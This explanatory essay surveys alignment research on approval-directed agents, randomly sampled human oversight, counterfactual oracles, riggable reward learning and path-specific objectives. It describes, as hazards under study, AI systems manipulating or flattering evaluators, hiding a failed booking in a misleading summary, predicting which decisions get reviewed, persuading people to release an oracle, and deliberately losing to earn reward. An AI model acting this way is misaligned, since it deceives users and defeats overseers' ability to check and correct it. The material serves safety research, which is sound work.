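*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) compares approval-directed agents with Daniel Dewey's observation-utility agents. Both are responses to wireheading, in which an agent takes control of the source of its own reward. Dewey's agent judges plans with its present utility function, so it has no incentive to hack its reward system. This solves what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem is that if the function measures how much a person likes the plan, the agent can often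 raise the score by manipulating the person.

An approval-directed agent applies Dewey's solution to the person. It asks the present Hugh to judge the plan to manipulate him, and he would presumably be appalled. This could help the booking assistant, whose reward model gives a high score to any conversation that ends with a delighted user. Under the approval rule, talking the user into delight is an action that the user judges before it has any effect on them.

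The protection is weaker when Hugh would welcome the influence. He would reject brainwashing, but he might well approve of a series of helpful conversations that gradually changed his standards. Byrnes (2026) argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that it is very hard to find a principled distinction between changing someone's goals through good advice and changing them through manipulation.

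Demski identified two open problems with the design. One is how far to trust the learned model of Hugh. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (March 2026), Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, explained why a model is unavoidable. A person considers several plans a second in everyday life, and useful AI systems would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations. The plans would also be expressed in terms of the AI's own model of the world, which people cannot read. A learned model therefore has to judge the plans in Hugh's place, and it may disagree with him.

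Demski shows how such a substitute can go wrong, using a system that learns from labelled examples what counts as building a bridge. Its developers can label playing itself a video of a bridge as a failure. But no label can rule out the interpretation that "building a bridge" means whatever people labelled that way in the training data, because that interpretation fits every possible label. Similarly, a model of Hugh's approval might learn to predict what appears in the approval record. Demski tentatively proposed having people classify made-up cases set in worlds where nobody is labelling anything. They would need the AI's concepts explained in human terms, which is itself a hard problem.

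The second open problem is how to compete with agents that plan ahead. A person outside the system can judge a finished invention that they could never have designed, but an approval-directed agent has to use its model of Hugh to evaluate half-formed ideas. Byrnes imagines an AI working on futuristic nanotechnology that considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". Hugh has no idea what those are, so the AI can't use an accurate model of him to tell whether the idea is worth pursuing.

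Christiano proposed strengthening the evaluator along with the agent. The agent, Arthur, could advise the human evaluator, Hugh, on how to give better ratings, or act as the evaluator for a more powerful successor. Christiano developed this into iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person uses AI help to make better judgements than they could alone, developers train a new AI to imitate those judgements, and the process repeats. Byrnes doubts that any of these algorithms would work very well. Some researchers have instead accepted the limits of human judgement. David Lindner described one such method on the podcast AXRP (2025), which restricts how far ahead agents plan so that they pursue only strategies people can understand and oversee.

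### Pride as a working example

Byrnes thinks the approval-directed idea may be worth rescuing from IDA, because people already do something similar when they act out of pride. In the March essay's example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. If Alex cared only about what Hugh would eventually say, the trick would be a good plan. But while still considering the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, and the plan immediately feels bad.

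This suggests the design is compatible with a capable mind, but it is weak evidence that the design is safe. Byrnes concedes that other motives can override the desire for the imagined Hugh's approval, and says he doesn't know whether the comparison helps with either of Demski's problems. A commenter asked what would correct imagined approval if it drifted from what is good. This is a real difficulty, since people can feel pride in what they imagine Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, and neither will ever correct them. Byrnes answered that he was studying something brains can do and had no plan for aligning AI.

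The real Hugh could correct Alex, but then Alex would be learning from recorded approval again. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, published in July 2026, Byrnes describes a related dilemma for developers of AI systems that keep learning. If they keep updating the system's sense of good and bad from new labels, it will eventually reach situations where the labels are wrong. If they stop, the system's understanding of the world will change until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept but leans towards continuing the updates.

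In the July essay, Byrnes is also less hopeful about training an AI to want one person's approval. Hugh will approve of some behaviour that is honest and some that only looks honest, but he will express approval in every training example. Byrnes therefore expects the AI to learn to come across well, which he thinks is easier than learning to be honest. An AI that wanted immediate approval would flatter people, and one that wanted their eventual approval would try to brainwash them. He now prefers to look for a source of pride that doesn't begin with another person's opinion. For example, an AI that disliked being confused might come to take pride in understanding things and explaining them truthfully.

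These predictions concern a hypothetical AI that learns the way a brain does. They are also an objection to the version of Arthur that learns from examples, since its evidence is a record of what Hugh said. They are a weaker objection to a system that could reliably work out what Hugh would say if he knew about the deception, but nobody has shown how to train such a system from ratings alone.

### Whether mistakes stay small

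Christiano's main argument for the design was that it seems to "fail gracefully". According to the Arbital essay, if Hugh feels apathetic and looks at the proposed actions only superficially, Arthur would behave lackadaisically, and people would soon notice unless Hugh had approved of hiding the problem. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the mistake, since its users would otherwise correct it. *Act based agents*, also on Arbital, adds that an agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed.

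Arthur can also help people correct it. The current-RF agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid was corrected because the user happened to be on its route. Arthur would make a detour to visit the user if Hugh would rate the visit highly. If Hugh would approve, it would also look for flaws in its own reasoning or accept a different evaluator. Another commenter pointed out that this flexibility creates a risk, because a manipulator who persuades Hugh once to hand over his role no longer has to influence any of his later decisions.

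The case for graceful failure is weaker when Arthur can search through many actions. In *In defense of maximization*, another Arbital essay, Christiano acknowledges that approval is only a proxy for good consequences, and that the two are especially likely to diverge at the extremes. Hugh might misunderstand the highest-rated action so badly that he expects impossibly good results from it. Or the action might come with an argument that exploits his weaknesses, or take over his computer as soon as he looks at it.

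Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful but would get a near-perfect rating by mistake. An agent that chose from ten random actions would come across one of these about once in a thousand decisions. An agent that searched 100,000 actions would almost certainly find one, and would probably choose it. Even if Hugh is apathetic and makes mistakes in no particular direction, a thorough search picks out the mistakes that produce the highest ratings.

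Christiano first answers that Hugh approves individual actions, so the agent doesn't search every possible future for one that satisfies a badly worded goal. Hugh can also get help from AI systems as capable as the one he is judging, such as by hearing two of them argue for different proposals. Slightly weaker systems can check the rating process in advance, which matters most for attacks that would succeed as soon as Hugh saw them.

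Christiano's last answer is to make the agent's internal workings approval-directed too. Otherwise, Arthur might use goal-directed methods to work out what Hugh would approve of, and those methods could find ways to fool Hugh. Instead, Arthur would take each step in its reasoning because Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh would not approve of looking for ways to fool him. Arthur can't check every operation against its model of Hugh, because running the model takes operations that would also need checking. At some level it must use ordinary routines, which Christiano hoped would be weaker than the evaluator.

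One commenter objected that Hugh can misjudge an internal step just as he can misjudge an action, so this only moves the errors down a level. *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice's collection of objections and replies, includes the concern that the best way to predict a person such as Hugh may involve creating processes inside the agent that pursue their own goals. These processes could eventually overpower the rule that was supposed to control them.

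The most important of Christiano's three big concerns was whether it is realistic to build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it. He guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed. His other two concerns were whether the agent would be useful without an extremely powerful evaluator and whether developers could define approval by examples alone, and he was cautiously optimistic about both. His claim about graceful failure is convincing when Hugh is careless or the model of him is rough, but much less so when a powerful search can look for the model's mistakes, unless the internal version works.

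### When thinking changes Hugh

Arthur might predict Hugh perfectly and still get a poor answer, because considering an action "at length" could change what Hugh cares about. Christiano warned in the original essay that a person who thought for a very long time, or who found themselves inside a thought experiment, might care less about the real world or become convinced that they were living in a simulation. If Arthur made its prediction by simulating Hugh in detail, the simulated Hugh would be correct to believe this.

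In this case Hugh's values have changed because of the conditions the developer chose, not because anyone tampered with him. Christiano thought this problem was much less severe for approval-directed agents than for an earlier proposal of his, which relied on an outlandish process of reflection. He suggested asking what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. Hugh's values and beliefs probably wouldn't change much in that time, and a few hours of thought are also easier to predict.

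However, shorter reflection gives up some of what was supposed to make the hypothetical Hugh more useful than the real one. A few hours is enough to decide whether to cross a bridge, but probably not to judge a new kind of nanotechnology. Hugh might need to study the subject for twenty years, and by then what he wants might have changed.

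## Consulting a human on a few random decisions

An approval-directed agent acts on an estimate of what Hugh would say, and nobody finds out whether the estimate is right unless someone asks him. In another of his Arbital essays, *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano proposed asking a real person about a tiny, randomly chosen share of decisions. He had in mind systems that trade assets, operate heavy machinery or fight wars. People don't have time to approve every decision such a system makes, and developers can't write down everything that matters. For example, a system that buys any asset it expects to cost more tomorrow might buy one that is about to be frozen, or one that causes legal or political trouble.

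### The coin

Each time the system needs feedback on a decision, it flips a biased coin, which has a 0.001% chance of heads in Christiano's example. If it comes up heads, the system gives a person the relevant context and asks for feedback, which may arrive long after the decision. Otherwise, it asks nobody. In both cases, the system predicts what the person would eventually say if the coin came up heads, and acts as though the person had said it. It can therefore act without waiting for a real answer, and use any answer that arrives later to check its prediction and learn from it.

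A system that makes ten million decisions a day would need about 100 consultations:

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00001 = 100$$

If each consultation takes half an hour, six or seven people can handle the randomly chosen decisions in a working day. Reviewing every decision at that pace would take 625,000 people. Christiano thought capable systems could manage with very few consultations, because they can draw on other evidence about people. For example, anyone who has heard "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker wouldn't want them dropped. A weak system might need to ask much more often, though many similar systems could share the answers.

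"What would this person have said?" is a vague question if nobody was ever going to ask them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 proposal for an AI that makes predictions and does not act, describes the extreme case: if a question's premise contradicts the training data, any probability can appear valid. With the coin, the premise is something that really happens. The system has to estimate

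$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{the person's feedback on this decision} \mid \text{heads}\right]$$

where the bar means "given". Each time the coin comes up heads, developers get a real answer to compare with the estimate.

This works only if the system can't predict the coin flip. If it had already predicted tails with certainty, "given heads" would contradict that prediction, and the question would be as vague as before. A system that could work out the next random number could also pass every check by predicting the person faithfully on heads while doing anything at all on tails.

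If the coin is unpredictable, developers can estimate how often the predictions are wrong. Suppose they find no wrong predictions in the first 1,000 consultations, which take ten days. They could then be 95% confident that the error rate over those days was below about 0.3%. At ten million decisions a day, there could still be up to about 30,000 wrong predictions daily.

Christiano also suggested a way to test whether the AI's prediction is better than the judgment of a person on the spot. Developers would record the context of a decision, let people deliberate on it at length, and see whether the AI or a hurried human had better predicted their conclusion. He thought the AI might do better where people decide quickly or under emotional pressure.

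### Compared with ordinary training

Developers usually collect examples, have people label them with the right answers, train a system on them and then deploy it. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano describes two well-known ways this goes wrong. The world can change after training, and the examples can contain accidental patterns that don't hold in use. For example, a booking assistant trained on holiday trips might learn that users never mind a later flight, and then book later flights for people who have meetings to attend.

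The coin addresses both problems because any decision can become a training example, and the coin selects examples only after the system has decided. The system keeps learning from the consulted cases, which are a random sample of the decisions it faces now, including the business trips. If it can't foresee which cases the coin will select, it can't tell those cases from the rest. Christiano concludes that a system that behaves well on the selected cases must behave well on the others too.

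He expected the scheme to be overkill for most purposes, and doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator to pick training examples. It mattered to him as a check on the extreme case. He had previously assumed that training with human involvement could not define correct behaviour for a sophisticated AI, and the scheme largely resolved the narrow versions of that worry.

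### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Random selection stops the system from treating the consulted cases differently, but the system can still influence the person. If feedback arrives after the action, as Hugh's scores did, an accurate prediction of that feedback will include any influence the action had on it. Christiano acknowledged that his loop doesn't fundamentally change whether a system has a motive to cut people out.

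In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) blocked this kind of influence for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle rewarded for accuracy can score well by giving an answer that makes itself true. For example, if everyone trusts the oracle and it forecasts that a company will collapse, investors may pull out and cause the collapse. A very capable oracle might also use its answers to persuade people to release it.

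Their "counterfactual oracle" earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. With a small probability, an event called an erasure occurs. An automated system then stores the answer where nobody can see it, waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. If no erasure occurs, the oracle receives zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. Its reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

Here $F$ is the quantity to forecast, $o$ is the oracle's answer, and $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure $E$ occurs and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a scoring rule, such as $-(F-o)^2$, that gives the best average score to an oracle that reports the expected value of $F$. The best answer is therefore $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. When the erasure occurs, the answer can't affect $F$, so a self-fulfilling forecast doesn't raise the score. A message that persuades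 someone to release the oracle doesn't raise it either, provided that the scoring system is secure and the oracle maximises only its score on the current question.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. Take a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast:

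| Forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5 |

An oracle scored on published forecasts would do best by forecasting 10.5, which comes true because people believe it. The counterfactual oracle learned to forecast 6. During training, its error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones.

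The design can work without the reward. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, showed that an ordinary predictor can serve the same purpose by forecasting what will happen assuming an erasure. Comparing this forecast with the one it makes without that assumption gives an estimate of how much the answer would change the outcome.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) connected the oracle to Christiano's loop. An erasure means that the coin has picked this case for training. The oracle learns from correct answers while in use, and its outputs must not affect those answers. To get the same protection in Christiano's loop, the person would have to give feedback before the system's action could reach them, which is easy for a proposed purchase but harder for a conversation with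 that person.

In the discussion under Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the score, so the oracle could still look for ways to hack it. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its error, would not train it to do that. A network might still pick up such a goal by accident. Dai concluded that developers need an oracle that tries to be accurate while ignoring any influence it has over the right answer, which he thought was a rather unnatural kind of agent. Evan Hubinger added that a network trained on one question at a time might still come to care about later ones.

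### Disasters the sample misses

Suppose one of the ten million decisions made each day is disastrous. If each decision has a one in 100,000 chance of being referred to a person, a person would be consulted about a disastrous one once every 274 years on average. Even then, the feedback might arrive after the disaster.

In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano pointed out that learning is slow when feedback is rare. If people review 1% of decisions, a system will on average make 99 bad decisions of a given kind before one gets negative feedback. If they review 0.001%, it will make about 100,000. He thought this was the biggest reason to consult people more often.

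Random checks can also miss the one step that matters. Christiano's example is a system that classifies the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 as odd or even. To check it, a program splits the range in half, gets the system's answer for each half and tests whether the answers are consistent. It then picks a half at random and repeats the process until it reaches a single number, which a person checks. If the system treats 1 as prime but makes no other mistake, its overall answer is wrong even though all its answers are consistent. The person catches the mistake only when the random path ends at 1, which happens once in 8,000 tries.

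One reply is to search for dangerous cases. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) describes a second AI that invents situations in which the first might do something catastrophic. Whenever it succeeds, developers add the case to the first system's training with a bad score. Christiano saw serious problems with the method and didn't think it could work alone. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains some of them. Users may search for harmful inputs with more resources than the testers had, and an intelligent system may behave well when it suspects that it is in training. Random selection handles this last problem better, because the reviewed cases are real decisions and the system has no sign of which ones they are. But if a system could escape all correction with a single act, the chance of that act being selected for review would be only one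 in 100,000.

The system could also ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. They proved that in the worst case, if the share of decisions the agent asks about shrinks to zero, it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, an agent that asks about unfamiliar inputs can become almost as safe as its mentor while asking less and less often. The second condition means, for example, that if a doctor can ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, a 3.1 mm spot in the same place is probably harmless too. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim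 and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for agents whose actions can permanently change their situation.

These guarantees hold only if the measure of similarity captures what makes a situation dangerous. An agent that mistakes a dangerous case for a familiar one won't ask for help, so developers would still want some random consultations to find mistakes in cases the agent treats as routine.

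### What the person gets to see

When the coin comes up heads, someone or something has to choose the "relevant context" to show the person. Suppose the booking assistant writes the summary and leaves out the error message from the failed flight booking. It correctly predicts that the person will approve of announcing that the flight is booked, so it passes the check. More consultations would not help, because they test only whether the system can predict the person's response to what they are shown.

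Christiano answers in *Steps towards safe AI from online learning* that rare consultations can be very thorough, with time for the kinds of AI help he suggested for Hugh. If reviewers always read the full log, the assistant has to predict the verdict of someone who has seen the error message, so a misleading summary gains it nothing. This requires that the developers keep control of the log and that the reviewers can understand it with whatever help they have.

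The person could also wait to see how things turn out, such as whether a building collapses. But the longer the delay, the more likely it is that the highest-rated plan will interfere with the evaluator, for instance by replacing them with someone more agreeable. Christiano suggests that the person check early on, with help from another AI, that the plan won't do this, and judge the plan's success later. He would also give honest work close to the highest score and punish any manipulation that people detect. For example, if honest work scores 0.95, successful manipulation scores 1 and detected manipulation scores −1, manipulation has the higher expected score only if its chance of success is above 97.5%.

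### When the two worlds differ

The coin makes consulted and unconsulted cases alike up to the flip, but they can differ afterwards. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that this defeats the purpose of a forecast that assumes nobody reads it, because whoever asks the question will read the answer. The fictional company, for example, earned 7.8 after the oracle had forecast 6.

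Heitzig would rather ask the oracle what will happen once people have read its answer, but several answers may be self-fulfilling. A start-up might have a 10% chance of success if the oracle announces 10%, and a 90% chance if it announces 90%. An oracle that can choose between these answers has power over the outcome, so Heitzig proposes that it report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed mathematical rule.

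This objection is weaker against predicted approval. Investors react to a published profit forecast, but a person's opinion of a purchase doesn't usually depend on whether a machine has predicted that opinion. However, the system's other decisions still shape the world the person lives in, and the system made nearly all of them without consulting a human.

Oracles have a similar problem. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect that when an answer is erased, people will ask again in other words. The outcome then reflects an answer that people did read, and the oracle learns from that outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke had already warned against putting an erased question to a second oracle. Rubi and Johannes also imagine two companies whose oracles forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as if nobody will read its own forecast but accounts for people reading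 the other's, so the pair can settle on a self-fulfilling price. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle whose erasures happen only in the imagined world it uses for planning. Its users never lose an answer, but they also get no real unread answers to check it against.

The decisions a booking assistant makes without consulting the user shape the user's standards. If a year of flattering conversations has made the user easier to please, they will be just as easy to please when the assistant consults them on a randomly chosen decision. The assistant will predict the new standards correctly, and the user's answers will match its predictions in every consultation.

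## Asking what would have been said under a default policy

If the booking assistant had not spent a year flattering the user, the user would probably have kept their old standards. A designer could therefore have the assistant aim for the feedback the user would have given if the assistant had followed a default policy, a fixed way of behaving that nobody has optimised to earn good ratings. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out the theory behind this for agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it. Such an agent has a reason to learn a goal that is easy to achieve.

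### Choosing a goal by choosing whom to ask

The paper's running example is a child who can ask one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and who treats the answer as final. Success comes more easily in banking, so a child who learns that banking is the right career gets a reward of 10, while one who learns that medicine is right gets 1. How far the child can exploit this depends on what the parents would say:

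| What the parents would say | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same career, equally likely to be either | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| Either career, each parent independently | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

When the parents always agree, the child learns the same fact from either of them and can't change it. But a child who already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" learns nothing by asking. The child chooses their own goal by choosing whom to ask, and asks the mother because becoming a banker is easier.

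The problem is less obvious when the parents answer independently. Each parent has an even chance of saying "banker", so the child can't make that answer more likely by choosing whom to ask. But the parents would disagree half the time, and then the child's choice of parent determines the career, even though the child doesn't know which career it will be.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if nothing the agent does can change the reward function it will end up with on average. Let $h$ be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, $\pi$ its policy, and $P(R \mid h)$ the probability that the process gives to the reward function $R$ after that history. The process is unriggable if

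$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\, R$$

is the same for every policy, both at the start and from any later point. With independent parents, the sum is $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ whichever parent the child asks, where $R_B$ rewards banking and $R_D$ rewards medicine.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world fix the right reward function and the agent merely finds out those facts. There must be a rule $P(R \mid \mu)$ that assigns reward functions to each possible world $\mu$, so that for every history

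$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The agent's actions affect only how much it learns about which world it is in. When the parents answer independently, no rule for which career is right in each family can meet this condition. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain that banking is right and may well be in this family, so the rule must make banking right there. A child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes equally certain of medicine, so the rule must make medicine right there too.

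### An agent that prefers to lose

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but an unriggable one can still lead to very bad behaviour. In the paper's chess example, a coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and it normally earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent may swap the two reward functions, so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because the agent has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win whether or not it swaps. But the agent will swap, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Swapping changes which reward function it has when it plays each colour, while leaving the overall probability of each reward function the same.

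*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, warns that even a process that updates a prior on evidence can be manipulated.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of possible worlds, that gives the same average reward function after every history. An agent that maximises expected reward behaves identically under both. For parents who answer independently, the matching rule assigns $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ to families where both would say "banker", $\tfrac{3}{2}R_D - \tfrac{1}{2}R_B$ where both would say "doctor", and an even mixture where they would disagree. If the mother says "banker", then either the father agrees with her or he doesn't, with equal probability, and the average is

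$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D\right) = R_B$$

which is what the child learned in the original version. The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds, because it covers the chess agent too. An agent that throws its games behaves just like one that is learning a fixed but very peculiar fact about what it should want. Putting a reward function beyond the agent's influence does not make it a good reward function.

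A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, whichever career is right, and that the child knows she will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking him yields 1. Yet asking the father would score 10 instead of 9 if banking were right, and 1 instead of 0 if medicine were. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never gives up reward in this way, and that every riggable process makes the agent do so under some relabelling of the reward functions it might learn.

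### The reward function in the envelope

The paper's remedy starts from a thought experiment about an envelope. If someone tells an agent to maximise the reward function they put in an envelope an hour ago, it can do nothing to change its goal. If they tell it to maximise whatever reward function is in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. If they tell it to maximise the reward function that *would* have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on, it can still write a message and put it in, but it gains nothing by doing so, because the message is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

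The same trick works for any learning process. The designer picks a default policy $\pi_0$ and defines the right reward function in each possible world as the one the process would have learned there if the agent had followed that policy:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

This has the form that uninfluenceable learning requires, because the right-hand side does not depend on what the agent actually does. If the child's default policy is to ask the mother, their goal is whatever she would say. They can still ask the father, but his answer is only evidence of what she would say. Armstrong and colleagues regard the counterfactual oracle, which earned a score only when nobody read its answer, as a version of the same idea.

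They tested the remedy on a grid of 12 squares. Money lies just north of the agent's starting square and a stethoscope just south. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The money is worth 10 if banking is right, the stethoscope is worth 1 if medicine is right, and each move costs 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, the ordinary learning process treats both careers as equally likely to be right. The default policy is to walk east three times, which takes the agent to the mother and then into a wall, where the episode ends. The researchers trained both kinds of agent by Q-learning, with 10% of moves left to exploration, and ran each set-up 1,000 times. The last two columns of this table count the mother's answer as correct:

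| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Reward it expects | Reward it really earns | Reward for the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either career, independently | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
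| The same career, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because only hearing it makes banking its goal. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids them, because half of the banker's reward still counts until it asks, and asking would leave it with a goal worth at most 1. When the parents answer independently, it goes to the father because he is closer. The counterfactual agent has no reason to do any of this, since its goal is the mother's answer whether or not it hears it.

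However, the mother's answer counts as correct only because the default policy goes to her. If that policy had gone west, the father would have been the authority, and the ordinary agent would have been right to consult him. A designer therefore can't learn from the experiments which parent to trust. The agents also started with correct beliefs about what the parents might say, whereas a real assistant would have to estimate what a user would have said if it had followed the default policy.

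### Corrections the default would not have produced

Everitt and colleagues compare this design with current-RF optimisation. An agent that ignores future corrections won't resist them but can't prepare for them, whereas a counterfactual agent can prepare. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the default policy might be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user behaves can predict that they would have corrected the settings, so it gathers diamonds from the start.

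This design also doesn't need a hand-written model of the evaluator. If an agent treats feedback as evidence of a hidden intended reward, the designer has to specify how a person with each possible intention would respond, because the agent never observes the intention and so can't learn how it affects feedback. A counterfactual agent can observe what causes real corrections and then work out which ones the default policy would have led to. This works only if the user's corrections have the same causes in the imagined case as in the real one, and working this out can take a lot of computation.

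The drawback is that the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the default. Suppose the booking assistant's default policy is to book only daytime flights, but it actually books a cheap overnight flight. The user arrives exhausted and tells it never to do that again. Under the default policy, the user would never have flown overnight or found out how much they hated it. The assistant could conclude that this hypothetical user has no objection to overnight flights, and book another one.

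Everitt and colleagues also warn that the agent still has an incentive to find out what the user would have said, and might do so by undesirable means such as forceful interrogation. As a safeguard, they suggest having the agent plan as though its present learning process will stay in use, so that it has no reason to stop the user from replacing that process. If the assistant starts to ignore sensible complaints, the user can switch it to a process that adopts the current reward function, corrections included. This partly answers Armstrong and colleagues' worry about their own remedy. They think a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance.

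### Ignoring gains made through the user

The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues give an agent no credit for gains made through delicate parts of the situation. They use a default more selectively than a method that replaces the whole reward function with a hypothetical one. A part is delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Political beliefs are an example, since it might be unethical for a designer even to rank them.

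Let $U$ be the agent's total reward, $a$ an action and $Z_a$ the state of the delicate parts after that action. An ordinary agent chooses $a$ to maximise $\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_a)]$. The path-specific version maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_{\bar a})]$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is the state the delicate parts would have been in after a default action $\bar a$. Everything else responds to the agent's real action. Farquhar and colleagues show that both current-RF optimisation and counterfactual reward functions fit this pattern, with the reward function itself as the delicate part. Current-RF optimisation holds it at its present value, while the counterfactual version uses the value it would have under the default policy.

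One example of the objective is an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so and gets 10. When the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long path and gets 1. In a test where 10% of its moves were random, this agent sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short path.

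Farquhar and colleagues intend this flexibility, since an agent should respond to the world as it finds it. It is more worrying when the agent is responding to an evaluator, because the agent starts each decision from the current situation. If an assistant has accidentally made the user easier to please, it will then plan around the user's lower standards. A counterfactual reward function that runs the default policy from the beginning would still be based on the user as they would have been under that policy.

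Such accidental changes may be common. Farquhar and colleagues also tested their objective on simulated recommender systems serving ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever topics they saw. During training, copies of the best-scoring recommenders periodically replaced the worst. This favoured recommenders that had made their users more predictable. The researchers marked preferences as delicate and tried three baselines: the users' initial preferences, the preferences they would have had after random recommendations, and a simple rule for how tastes develop. All three slowed the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations changed what users liked, and accurate ones changed it faster because they showed people the same topics more often.

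The objective removes the agent's reason to change people, but it is safe only if the changes the agent causes unintentionally are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and say it is hard to prove. The objective is also hard to calculate outside a simulator. Beyond a single step, experiments generally can't identify an action's effect along only some causal paths. Nobody can observe the same user both with and without the assistant's influence, so designers have to rely on assumptions about how the two cases relate.

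### Which default?

A user's preferences would change even if the assistant did nothing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food. If she would have changed her mind whatever the assistant did, nobody has manipulated her, but the assistant still has to decide whether to follow her earlier instructions or her new ones.

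Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such cases. One of them, which they call natural shifts reward, is close to both the counterfactual and the path-specific designs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_0)\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is a state of mind, which includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, and $R_\theta$ is how someone in that state of mind would rate an action. The objective scores each step using the states of mind the person might have been in by then if the AI had done nothing. This avoids a problem with using the person's initial preferences throughout, which could lock those preferences in. A therapy chatbot that optimised for a patient's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would have come to question. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*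 (2026) makes a similar point about societies: a system that closely follows people's past preferences becomes less and less aligned with them as the world changes.

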